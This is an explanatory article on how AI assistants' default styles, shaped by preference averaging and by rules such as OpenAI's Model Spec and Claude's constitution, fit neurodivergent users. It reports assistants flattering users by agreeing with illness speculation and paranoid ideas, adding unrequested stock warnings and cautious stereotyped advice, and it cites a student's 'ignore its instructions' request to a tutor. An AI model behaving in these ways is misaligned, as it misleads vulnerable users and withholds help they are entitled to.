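# Adapting AI assistants to neurodivergent users

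## Neurodivergence and the user an assistant assumes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer everyone in much the same way until someone tells them otherwise. This standard behaviour suits the preferences of an assumed default user, who is a typical person. Neurodivergent people, such as those with ADHD, autism or dyslexia, have minds that work differently from what those around them treat as typical. People whose minds work in the typical way are neurotypical. Neurodivergent users often ask an assistant for smaller steps, explicit structure, reminders or plain wording. An assistant that provides this help risks steering people for their own good without being asked, and people can come to rely on the help in ways they do not want.

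Suppose a man with ADHD tells an assistant that his tax return is seven months late and asks how to start. The assistant gives an accurate six-hundred-word reply under five headings: penalties, records to gather, filing online or hiring an accountant, common deductions, and payment plans. He reads as far as the records, remembers that half of them are in a box somewhere, and closes the window. He already knew roughly what a tax return involves, and after the reply he still had to pick a first step from about twenty. Two lines telling him to find last year's return and come back when he has it might have helped him start. Another user with ADHD might find those two lines maddening because she wants to see the whole job before starting.

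### How an assistant gets its default style

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it further on people's judgments, often by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer pools their picks and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a single score predicting how well people will receive it. The developer then adjusts the assistant until its answers score high. If raters favour thorough answers with headings, the assistant learns to write them.

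The raters are seldom a cross-section of users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. One volunteer project attracted more than 13,000 contributors working in 35 languages, but 89.1% of them identified as male and the median age was 26. These figures don't show how many were neurodivergent.

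Developers use written rules as well as ratings. A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its models should behave, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference. Users and developers can change tone, depth and format, but rules with more authority are harder to override. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and evaluates them against it. Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's constitution, emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

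The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company or an outside developer places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A company can change it overnight for everybody. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record such a change in January 2026, when the company made the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. The same month, it cut another model's reasoning time because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. In May it updated a later model to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Most users may well have welcomed that, but anyone who relied on the bullets to keep their place had to notice the change and ask for them back.

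The user controls only the last layers. Custom instructions are requests that a user writes once and the product applies to every chat. Memory is information the product keeps from earlier conversations. Settings menus add a few more controls, such as warmth and emoji use in ChatGPT. To use any of these, a person has to discover that the option exists, work out what to ask for and write it down, which is the same sort of task as the tax return. Many neurodivergent users do this anyway. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes people who write prompts by hand to state their condition and the output structure they want.

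OpenAI has moved some of this burden from the user to the model. Its revision of the Spec on October 29, 2026 removed most of the detailed style guidance and left style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also added guidance on memory. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that a request made in one setting should not become a fixed preference unless the user says so. If the man with the late return asks for two-line answers that evening, the assistant should not assume he wants them on every topic.

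However, the revision cannot remove the default. A new user's first message gives very little evidence of what they like, and the model has to answer in some style. With fewer written rules, that style presumably depends more on training. The rules also describe what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company concedes that its models do not yet fully follow them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

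### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the tax question. Ninety prefer A, the full guide, and ten prefer B, the single first step. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of such choices, gives each reply a score and sets the probability that a rater picks A at 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A 90% share for A means d is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. An assistant that only maximises the score then gives A to everyone, including the ten who preferred B.

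The figure 2.2 also does not show who disagreed. A hundred people who each pick A nine times in ten produce the same gap as ninety who always want A and ten who always want B. The choices of B are mostly noise in the first case, but in the second they reflect what ten people need. The pooled score cannot distinguish the two cases because the standard model assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists this assumption among the method's statistical problems. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), likewise separates raters' mistakes from real ambiguity, where one user prefers a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose.

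Giving everyone A is still a reasonable choice for a developer who knows nothing about who is asking, because it satisfies 90 people in 100. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, a particular strength of penalty would make the assistant give A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, at random. This would satisfy only 82 people in 100 on average, because the 90 who want A would get it 90% of the time and the 10 who want B would get it 10% of the time. Satisfying all 100 requires finding out which answer each person wants.

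Tuning an assistant to majority preferences is a bigger problem because answers differ in several respects. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct responses and 40% preferring nuanced caveats, and points out that someone in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that suits them on none of the three. People who are usually in the majority can be poorly served too. If 60% of people side with the majority on each of three independent questions of style, only about 22% side with it on all three. With ten questions and majorities of 90%, the figure is about 35%. Real preferences are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but an assistant tuned to the popular choice on every point can fit fairly few people.

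*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated disagreement among 60 raters, split into three equal groups. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical or formal answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and produced 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. The comparisons showed three groups, each internally consistent but at odds with the others. The experiment shows that disagreement can have a structure that a single score would hide, but not how real raters divide, because the researchers chose the groups themselves.

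One proposed repair, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward model for each group and optimises for whichever group fares worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that this method performs poorly when the worst-served group is also a minority, as is the case with the ten raters. The paper's alternative, which learns from traits that the groups share, raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

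It is debatable how much of this is unjust. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean the failure to consider minority preferences when it is ethically important to consider them. That condition matters because some preferences, such as tastes in fonts, do not all need equal weight. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) makes the much broader charge that preference training builds majority norms into models and systematically penalises language that departs from neurotypical convention. The averaging example makes such an effect plausible but does not establish it, because we cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the ten who chose B were neurodivergent.

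### Conditions that vary from person to person

Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) involves lasting difficulty in regulating attention, often with restlessness or impulsiveness. Autism involves differences in social communication, along with focused interests, a need for predictability, or unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. Dyslexia is a persistent difficulty in reading and spelling words accurately and fluently. Executive function is the set of mental processes people use to plan, start, switch between, remember and finish tasks. It is not a diagnosis, but it is often unreliable in people with ADHD and in many autistic people.

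Filing a tax return draws on nearly all of those processes, and so does getting help. *Neurodivergence and Digital Accessibility* (Dodd, 2026), a summary of 88 research papers, describes a study of online ADHD communities. The study found that getting a diagnosis involves several administrative steps, which demand the same functions that the assessment is supposed to evaluate.

Autism and ADHD differ, at least on average. Dolan (2026), in *Autism and ADHD traits appear to follow different social paths*, reports a study of 9,619 Japanese students in which autistic traits were associated with later trouble with peers, while ADHD traits were associated with academic struggles and behavioural difficulties. Petrova (2026), in *Brain scans reveal opposite reward responses in ADHD and autism*, reports a meta-analysis that found atypical brain responses to reward in both conditions, but in opposite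 directions. These findings count against treating autistic users and users with ADHD as a single kind of user, but the reward results are far from enough to support a rule that one group likes progress badges and the other does not.

People also vary within each diagnosis, and many have more than one. Dolan (2026) reports in *The profile of adults diagnosed with autism has shifted markedly since 2010* that first diagnoses of autism in adulthood in the United Kingdom and Sweden have risen fastest since 2010 among women and young adults, and that the people receiving them now more often have a history of anxiety, depression or ADHD. A design based on older studies of autistic adults may therefore suit a different population from the one now using it. Clinicians also see people who do not fit diagnostic categories neatly. In the foreword to Fonagy, Baird and Wessely's *Independent review into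 prevalence and support for mental health conditions* (2026), Fonagy credits Baird, a paediatrician, with keeping attention on children whose difficulties rarely fit professionals' categories.

### What the word "neurodivergent" covers

The umbrella term is looser still. *An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity* uses "neurodivergent" for individuals and "neurodiverse" for groups whose members differ from one another in how their minds work, so a neurodiverse group can include neurotypical people. Experts also disagree about which conditions the umbrella term covers. Durham University's *What autistic people and those with ADHD and dyslexia really think* reports that some keep it for developmental differences such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, while others extend it to mental health conditions.

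*New psychiatry review finds little consensus on which conditions count as "neurodivergent"* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *JAMA Psychiatry* by Alessio Bellato of the University of Southampton and an international team. They screened nearly 4,000 papers and kept the 134 that explicitly called their participants neurodivergent or neurodiverse. These studies covered 151,134 people and applied the labels to 24 distinct diagnoses, from autism and ADHD to anxiety and stroke. Nearly 42% of the papers gave no definition. More than three-quarters had appeared since the start of 2024, and over 92% of the studies took place in high-income countries. Most relied on participants' own account of their condition. This is a weakness in clinical research, but it matters less for an assistant, which will seldom have more than the user's word.

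A single "neurodivergent" switch that turns on short paragraphs, bullet points and offers of reminders can serve some of its users badly. A stroke survivor who struggles to find words, a dyslexic lawyer who wants long answers read aloud and an anxious student who dreads reminders could all turn it on. Research that groups neurodivergent participants together has the same problem. If a trial finds that they liked bullet points, nobody can tell whether the dyslexic participants did unless the researchers report their results separately. A control for the size of steps avoids this problem because it works for anyone who wants smaller steps, whatever their diagnosis.

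Many people still find the label "neurodivergent" useful. In *A lovely safe umbrella to describe yourself with*, a survey of 901 neurodivergent adults in the United Kingdom, almost everyone knew the terminology and 74.8% used it about themselves, according to Patient Care Online (2025). Respondents valued it most when they had several conditions or an uncertain diagnosis, and some felt safer using it in unfamiliar settings than naming a condition. *Divergent, minority or spicy*, a survey of 740 adults with autism, ADHD, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD, found that people with both autism and ADHD felt most connected to the label and dyslexic people felt least connected. Dolan adds that every group was less comfortable with the label than with their specific diagnosis.

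### Medical, social and neurodiversity views of disability

Whether the man with the tax return has a disorder, faces a badly made form or has a different sort of mind depends on how one defines disability. The medical model places disability in the person, who has a condition that causes difficulties and that clinicians diagnose and treat. People get medication through this model, and often the paperwork that entitles them to adjustments. Critics object that it makes the typical mind the standard of health. Dodd cites a review of 27 emotional regulation questionnaires used in research with ADHD adults, in which 20 contained loaded wording such as "too" or "excessively". Such wording builds the assumption of a deficit into the questions.

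British disability activists developed the social model in the 1970s. It separates impairment, a feature of the person, from disability, which society imposes by building for other people. A staircase disables a wheelchair user. A clinic disables a patient with ADHD when it demands precise appointment-keeping and repeated reauthorisation of a prescription, which one author in Dodd's summary calls "executive dysfunction by design". The main objection, which the sociologist Tom Shakespeare has pressed, is that some difficulties would remain in any surroundings. Pain is the usual example. Similarly, a one-page tax form would help a great deal, but a person with ADHD might still find it hard to start.

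The neurodiversity view, which autistic activists began to develop in the mid-1990s, treats such differences as natural human variation. Hoare et al. (2026), in *Towards aligned, responsive and rigorous appraisal of neurodiversity affirming mental health research*, base it on human rights and social models and contrast it with deficit-focused, medicalised explanations. Critics object that "variation" understates a condition that leaves someone unable to speak or live safely alone. *A neurodiverse perspective on autism spectrum disorder* partly agrees, accepting that profound presentations and co-occurring conditions may warrant treatment. It also notes that the movement's advocates acknowledge the challenges, so the objection applies more to the slogan of "natural variation" than to the advocates' considered position.

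A designer can borrow from all of these approaches. One who thinks medically might build the assistant to strengthen the man's planning, one who thinks socially might have it shorten the form, and one who starts from neurodiversity might question why the six-hundred-word guide was the standard answer. Companies do mix the approaches, though not always candidly. Dodd describes a study of 38 autism technology start-ups that relied heavily on medical language on their websites while selectively using neurodiversity terms in their marketing.

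### Words for support and its risks

Scaffolding is support that lets a person do a task they can't yet do alone, or can't do reliably. If the assistant takes the man through his return one step at a time, it is scaffolding the task. Fading is the planned, gradual withdrawal of that support as he becomes able to do without it. The assistant might give him larger steps next year, and perhaps only a checklist the year after. Lasting support is given with no plan to withdraw it. Glasses are a familiar example, since nobody expects wearing them to teach a person to see well without them.

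Most dependence on support is harmless. It becomes a problem when the person would not endorse it on reflection, or when losing the support would harm them. A man who is content to use reminders for life may have no problem until the company withdraws the product.

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The assistant would be paternalistic if the man asked for one step and it gave him the full guide on the ground that he ought to know about the penalties. Developers can build in paternalism with good intentions. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand what people intend. The new Spec itself, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism or worse.

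Masking is hiding neurodivergent traits to appear neurotypical, as when an autistic person forces eye contact or rehearses small talk before a meeting. An assistant can encourage masking without anyone intending it, for instance by softening a blunt email when the user only wanted the spelling checked.

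## What neurodivergent users ask of assistants and what they report

Most evidence on what neurodivergent people want from an assistant comes from their own accounts in forum posts and interviews. Their requests fall into four groups: structure, reminders and help getting started, communication, and emotional support. The same people also have many complaints, some of them about features they praise.

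### Forum posts, interviews and chat logs

In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025) searched 61 neurodivergent Reddit communities for posts about AI written between November 2022 and January 2024. Only autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety (a persistent fear of social situations) had enough posts to study. They read 1,653 posts, comments and replies from those four groups and sorted what people did with language models into 20 uses in five areas. The table gives the share of entries for each condition that mentioned each area.

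| Area of use | Autism | Social anxiety | ADHD | Dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional well-being | 28% | 34% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Mental health support | 8% | 12% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Communication with other people | 35% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| Learning | 7% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Work and productivity | 8% | 6% | 26% | 14% |

The shares of posts differ a lot between conditions, but what people post depends on the forum. For example, a dyslexic person who vents to ChatGPT has little reason to mention it in a community about reading and spelling.

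In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied only autistic users, over a longer period. They searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, and used a language model to discard about a third as irrelevant. That left 3,984 posts by people who identified themselves as autistic. One researcher then coded 239 excerpts about benefits and 50 about risks. People who gave up on ChatGPT have less reason to keep posting about it, so this ratio of nearly five to one doesn't show that benefits outnumber risks by that much.

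Interview studies reach far fewer people than studies of old Reddit posts, but they let researchers ask follow-up questions. *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* (Giri, Brady and Marathe, 2026) is based on 50-minute video interviews with 23 adults recruited through Reddit and university mailing lists in the American Midwest. Most were between 18 and 34 and comfortable with technology. *Rethinking Productivity with GenAI* (Jamshed, Naseem and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 university students with conditions including ADHD, autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

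All of these people described their use from memory. *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* (Hall, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 348 chat logs from 271 users of a career chatbot on Mentra, an employment platform for neurodivergent people. The chatbot offered four topics to choose from, though, so the menu steered what people asked.

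None of these samples includes a neurotypical comparison group, so the studies can show that neurodivergent users have these needs but not that the needs are specific to them. Many neurotypical people also want a long document summarised or an email softened. The missing comparison matters little to a designer who makes the controls available to everyone.

### Structure, reminders and getting started

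Some users ask assistants to structure information so that they can use it. Posters with ADHD described losing their place in long documents and having ChatGPT pull out the main points. Autistic posters pasted in jumbled thoughts and asked the assistant to put them in order. Students interviewed by Jamshed and colleagues had an assistant break course material into pieces that suited the way they learn. Some adults interviewed by Giri and colleagues asked for summaries of emotionally charged messages so that the originals would not overwhelm them.

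Neurodivergent users who want structure do not always want less text. *Flying with Co-Pilot* (Given, 2025) collects accounts from neurodivergent civil servants who used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Maddy Lunskey wanted more detail than colleagues had time to give, so Lunskey would tell Copilot the job role and the level of detail, and have it explain unfamiliar terms during meetings. A colleague, Sarusha Navaratnarajah, tended to write long-winded emails and used Copilot to make them concise. A rule that neurodivergent staff prefer shorter answers would have suited only one of them. Both accounts appeared on their employer's blog, where accounts of failure are unlikely to appear.

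Getting started is a separate problem, as the man with the late tax return found. Several autistic users described it in the posts that Ma and colleagues collected. One, stuck in what the poster called task paralysis, listed everything that needed doing and asked ChatGPT to prioritise it. Another said they only had to put in the raw material and ChatGPT would make the start. About a quarter of the excerpts about benefits concerned this kind of help, which included summaries and daily routines.

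It is hard to tell how common each request is among people with ADHD. Carik and colleagues break down what ADHD posters wanted for work and productivity, with summaries at 62.5% and prioritising tasks at about 32%, but the four figures in that column add up to more than 140% when they should add up to 100%. The posts show that people make both requests, but the figures can't be used to rank them.

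The reminders described in these studies are mostly ones that users wish they had. One poster with ADHD wanted an AI "executive coach" that would set out the day's goals, schedule tasks, and prompt the user to take breaks and switch tasks. The students interviewed by Jamshed and colleagues hoped for an assistant that would manage their schedules and keep track of their energy. Most of the help people described receiving began when they typed a message, which is awkward for someone who has difficulty starting things, because they also have to start the conversation.

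In the meantime, users write their own prompts. Members of the ADHD forums shared one that makes ChatGPT ask for the day's tasks and then rank them, easiest first, to build momentum. An autistic poster found a popular life-coach prompt useless because it tells the assistant to keep asking detailed questions, and being questioned makes the poster's mind go blank, so the poster rewrote it. Other users struggle to write or adapt prompts. Trouble with prompting accounted for about half of the difficulties that ADHD posters raised, and for the students, finding a working prompt by trial and error used up the time and attention they were hoping to save. Many students knew only the basic features and did not know they could customise the tool.

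### Communication and emotional support

Help with communication was the most common use among autistic people in both collections of posts. It accounted for 35% of the autism entries that Carik and colleagues read and 36% of the benefit excerpts in the study by Ma and colleagues. Users ask the assistant to soften blunt drafts and to explain what the sender of a confusing message meant. One autistic worker wanted to tell a colleague that three requests in a week had produced only a vague "later". ChatGPT turned this into a calm note that described the fault and asked the colleague to take the lead on fixing it. Others use the assistant to rehearse hard conversations.

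Many of the same users worry about the effects of relying on this help. Twelve of the 23 adults interviewed by Giri and colleagues described AI as a tool for masking, because it produces text that hides their autistic or ADHD way of writing. One autistic poster in the study by Ma and colleagues had used ChatGPT so much that they could no longer send an email without it, and called this the "ultimate masking". Students complained that suggested wording was dry or corporate and no longer sounded like them. Users can therefore be grateful for help with each email and still regret the habit. These reports are not a case against the help, since some people are happy to hand over the tone of a work email, which they regard as a formula anyway.

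In the table, emotional well-being accounts for 34% of the social anxiety entries and 28% of the autism entries. People fairly consistently said they used ChatGPT for this because it is available at any hour, it does not get tired of repeated questions, and they don't have to mask with it. An autistic user at a swimming pool typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that the reply helped. Some posters used it for therapy exercises when their therapist was unavailable, and others used it because they couldn't afford a therapist. In *Neurodivergent Students' Perceptions of AI*, 21 undergraduates told interviewers that AI tools supported their emotional regulation and confidence.

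The dangers are more serious when users confide in an assistant than when they ask it for summaries. Eight of the 23 adults Giri and colleagues interviewed used AI in place of human contact, some to avoid burdening friends. One autistic poster on Reddit had no social connection other than daily chats with ChatGPT. People in distress also disclose things they would otherwise keep private, and one interviewee said, "I kind of just pretend I don't see any privacy issues." ChatGPT's tendency to go along with users makes it easy to confide in but unreliable when they are wrong. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the largest group of risk excerpts, 18 of the 50, concerned ChatGPT agreeing with speculation about illness or with paranoid ideas.

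Neither study can show whether such use leaves people better or worse off, because the posts were each written at one moment. ChatGPT may make someone with no other company less lonely, or it may make it easier for them to go on without other company. Some users are aware of this second possibility. One autistic poster feared giving up real friends and planned to set limits in advance.

### Complaints about the answers

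Some users find that the assistant's answers don't reflect the way they think. A poster with ADHD called ChatGPT's outputs "very neurotypical" and described prompting it many times to get something closer to their own thinking. Another blamed the training data, which come from the internet and so reflect the majority. That guess is reasonable and resembles the averaging problem with human ratings, but users can't see the cause from the outside.

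By Carik and colleagues' percentages, the complaint that answers are neurotypical appears in about 1.3% of the autism entries and 1.7% of the ADHD entries, or perhaps a dozen in all, given roughly 400 entries for each condition. The figures are low partly because most posts were about something else, and people may put up with an ill-fitting answer without identifying it as neurotypical. Even so, the study is much better evidence that the complaint exists than that most neurodivergent users share it. The researchers concede that nobody yet understands well what makes an answer neurotypical, so the complaint is hard to act on.

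In about 8% of their entries, dyslexic posters complained that they still had to read everything ChatGPT wrote. Voice features have since become common, so products now at least partly meet this need. An autistic user objected to moderation because attempts to discuss autism in negative terms kept prompting stock reminders about the variety of the spectrum. Disclosing a diagnosis may also make the advice worse, since chatbots relied heavily on stereotypes in an audit described in PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice*.

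### The Copilot pilot in a UK government department

A workplace trial can include people who, unlike forum posters, did not choose to write about AI. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Staff had the licences from October to December 2024. About 70% went to volunteers, and the department assigned the rest at random.

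In November the evaluators asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how satisfied they were. The response rate was 32%, which gave 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers. Of the respondents, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied, under 1% were dissatisfied and 19% skipped the question. Among those who answered it, about 88% were satisfied or very satisfied. Volunteers were no more satisfied than people who had received a licence at random, which is some reassurance, but the views of the two-thirds who did not respond are unknown.

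The department's summary states that neurodiverse colleagues were "statistically significantly more satisfied" than other users, but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. The evaluators used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the ratings together and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain. For satisfaction, the p-value was 0.0998, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the groups did not really differ. That narrowly meets the 90% confidence level the evaluators accepted, but not the 95% level that researchers more often require. The difference in willingness to recommend Copilot to a colleague was significant at the 95% level, with a p-value of 0.035.

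The evaluators made 14 comparisons, testing seven groups defined by health or disability on two outcomes each. Even if none of the groups differed, one or two of the 14 would be expected to reach significance at the 90% level by chance. Three did, two of them for neurodiverse staff and the third for people with any condition, a group that includes neurodiverse staff. The results for neurodiverse staff may well be real, but they would need repeating before anyone relied on them.

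The Department for Business and Trade does not publish the number of neurodiverse respondents or the size of the difference. The group's membership is also unclear. The diary asked about conditions that affect a person's ability to do daily work, so an autistic official who sees no such effect might have answered no and been counted in the comparison group. Respondents in a separate category, "learning difficulty or disability", showed no significant difference on either outcome. Dyslexia could fall under either label, and the evaluators do not say where they put it.

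The interviews add some detail but are weak evidence, since only two of the 13 pilot users interviewed had reported a neurodiverse condition. A user with ADHD told the evaluators that Copilot had "levelled the playing field". A dyslexic user called it "not revolutionary" but said it had made them more confident in writing up reports.

Satisfaction does not show that people worked better. In the pilot, diary keepers thought Copilot saved them time on data analysis, and at least 74% of the entries for that task recorded satisfaction. The evaluators then watched a few people do a set analysis in Excel. Those with Copilot took about 25 minutes and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without it took under 21 minutes and scored 2.7. On summarising reports, Copilot users were much faster and also more accurate. With only 11 sessions across all the tasks, differences in skill could explain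 either result. The sampling also excluded people with a health condition that affected their work, so the exercise provides almost no evidence about the staff who, according to the evaluation, particularly benefit.

The evaluators also found no robust evidence that time savings raised productivity, but they had collected little data on the question. The pilot therefore doesn't establish whether Copilot makes neurodivergent employees more productive.

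A productivity figure would miss some benefits. One user with a hearing disability described having to concentrate completely in every meeting, and being able to relax a little once Copilot was keeping a record. That person might produce the same work but go home less tired. Satisfaction ratings can capture this kind of gain, so they are worth collecting alongside performance measures.

When the pilot ended after only three months, the department took the licences back. Some users found it difficult to readjust, and the difficulty seemed greater among those with disabilities. Dependence on an assistant is a problem because users can lose access to it in this way.

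### Use at work in the United States

The widest sample comes from an online survey of 2,073 American adults, 614 of whom identified as neurodivergent. The Harris Poll ran the survey in March 2026 for Understood.org, a nonprofit that supports people with learning and thinking differences. *“Neurodiversity at Work” Survey Reveals Persistent Stigma and Role for AI* (Understood.org, 2026) reports that 78% of neurodivergent employees use AI tools at work, compared with 59% of neurotypical employees. It also reports that 56% of neurodivergent employees said AI had made them more confident about applying for senior jobs they had previously avoided because of the paperwork or organising involved, compared with 45% of neurotypical employees.

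A gap of 19 percentage points is probably too large to be sampling error, even though the published margin of 2.5 points applies only to the full sample. Age is a more likely explanation for part of it. Nearly half of Generation Z identified as neurodivergent in this survey, against 31% of all adults, so if younger workers also use AI more, some of the gap would appear even if neurodivergence had no effect. That 31% is also a broad group, based on self-identification. Using a tool at work doesn't show that it meets the user's needs, since some of the 78% may use Copilot because it came with their laptop.

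### People the studies miss

Nearly everyone in these studies already uses AI and can write about it fluently. Few non-users appear, although some have thought carefully about why they avoid it. Sixteen of the 50 risk excerpts in the study by Ma and colleagues concerned ethical objections, such as environmental damage and the use of other people's work. One autistic poster had stopped using AI for such reasons, while accepting that it can make life easier. Some students with OCD were reluctant to disturb study routines that already worked. At the other extreme, *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* (Mankoff, 2025) describes research on successful early adopters, who have by definition overcome the obstacles that stop other people.

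Older adults are scarce too. Giri and colleagues interviewed none, and a retired person who was diagnosed with autism at 65 may want quite different help from a student with an essay due. University students and civil servants have also shown they can handle a good deal of reading and administration. The forum studies used posts in English, and both interview samples are small.

The most serious omission is people with intellectual disabilities, who have lasting difficulty with learning and reasoning and often need support in daily life. None of these studies reports on them separately. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the posts they studied probably leave out autistic people who do not speak or who have higher support needs. Many people in these groups could benefit more than any of the interviewed students from plain wording and instructions given one step at a time, and they may be less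 able to notice an error that an assistant states confidently. They are also the least likely to post a better prompt on Reddit, so a company that relied on forums to learn what its users need would not hear from them.

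## Deciding where adaptation is set: shared rules, product settings or personal instructions

A developer can write an adaptation into the rules that shape every conversation, a company can build it into the product as a setting or feature, or a user can ask for it in words. This choice largely decides who gets the adaptation, because people who write good prompts can already get much of what they want, while everyone else depends on what the developer has made standard or put in a menu. Some requests work in only one of these places. For example, a user can't get a reminder at nine in the morning by prompting the model unless the product can schedule one.

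### How OpenAI ranks instructions

Assistants often receive instructions that conflict. A tutoring company may want its assistant to give hints only, while a student wants the answer. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec settles such conflicts with a chain of command, which gives every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who sets it | What can change it | Example |
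|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nothing anyone writes in a conversation | No help with making biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The company building on the model, or a default in the Spec | The developer, or a higher rule from OpenAI | A maths tutor that gives hints only |
| User | The person chatting, or a default in the Spec | An explicit instruction from the user or developer | Truthfulness and objectivity |
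| Guideline | A default in the Spec | An explicit instruction, or context alone | Tone and format |

Most of what neurodivergent users ask for is at the bottom of this table. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing, and the model can shorten its answers for someone who writes in short bursts and keeps asking "what's next?" Only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness, as when a user writing satire asks for invented government statistics. OpenAI calls such defaults "anchors for trust and predictability" and argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change visible.

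Developers' instructions take priority over users' instructions, which can block an adaptation. In one of the Spec's examples, a 14- or 15-year-old tells a maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The correct reply offers to work through it together and asks the student how to begin. That would be poor help for someone like the autistic poster whose mind goes blank under questioning, but only the tutoring company can change the rule.

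*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, compares the newest edition of the Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, with the August edition. It reports that the new edition is the eighth since May 2024 and keeps the five levels. Mowshowitz also compared the two editions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the "red-line" principles the same.

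One of those red lines is that customization and personalization in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override any principle above guideline level. This seems to contradict the rule that a user can explicitly override a user-level default, but the limit most likely applies to the company and its features. A cheerful personality preset, or a stored note that someone likes reassurance, may change the tone of an answer but not its truthfulness. A standing custom instruction is harder to classify because it is both an explicit request and a form of personalization, and the wording of the red line does not make clear which rule applies.

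The October 2025 edition also describes the default user. Unless told otherwise, the model should weakly assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an "average, reasonable human being", and it should avoid trivial clarifying questions. But this guidance discourages the kind of question that might have revealed that the man with the late tax return wanted one step, not a guide.

### How Claude's constitution differs

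Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Anthropic sets the outer limits, companies that build products on Claude adjust its behaviour within them, and users adjust it further within what those companies allow. A few hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, apply regardless of instructions. For most other matters, Anthropic explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgment. A user's instruction tells Claude more about the situation, which changes the best response but not Claude's underlying values.

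Anthropic wants Claude to consider a person's deeper aims and long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate request, without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, a test that matters when support might fade. These instructions are hard to follow because attending to wellbeing requires judging what is good for someone, and a model trained mostly on typical people's accounts of a good life may judge wrongly. For example, it might treat an autistic user's contented solitude as a problem to solve.

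The two documents have much the same effect on requests about format, since either model should give the man his single step. They differ more over honesty. OpenAI makes truthfulness a strong default that a user can explicitly relax. Anthropic holds Claude to a nearly absolute standard for anything it sincerely asserts and rules out even white lies, though fiction and persuasive essays do not count as lies.

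Mowshowitz thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. A model that relies on judgment is better at handling needs that nobody foresaw, which include many neurodivergent needs. Ranked rules make it easier to tell in advance what the model should do, and to show afterwards that it did something else.

### The case for one set of rules

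As OpenAI argues, a shared default lets people predict how an assistant will answer without writing their own instructions every time. This predictability probably matters more to people who find unexpected change distressing, as many autistic people do, than to the average user, though it matters less if the predictable answer is wrong.

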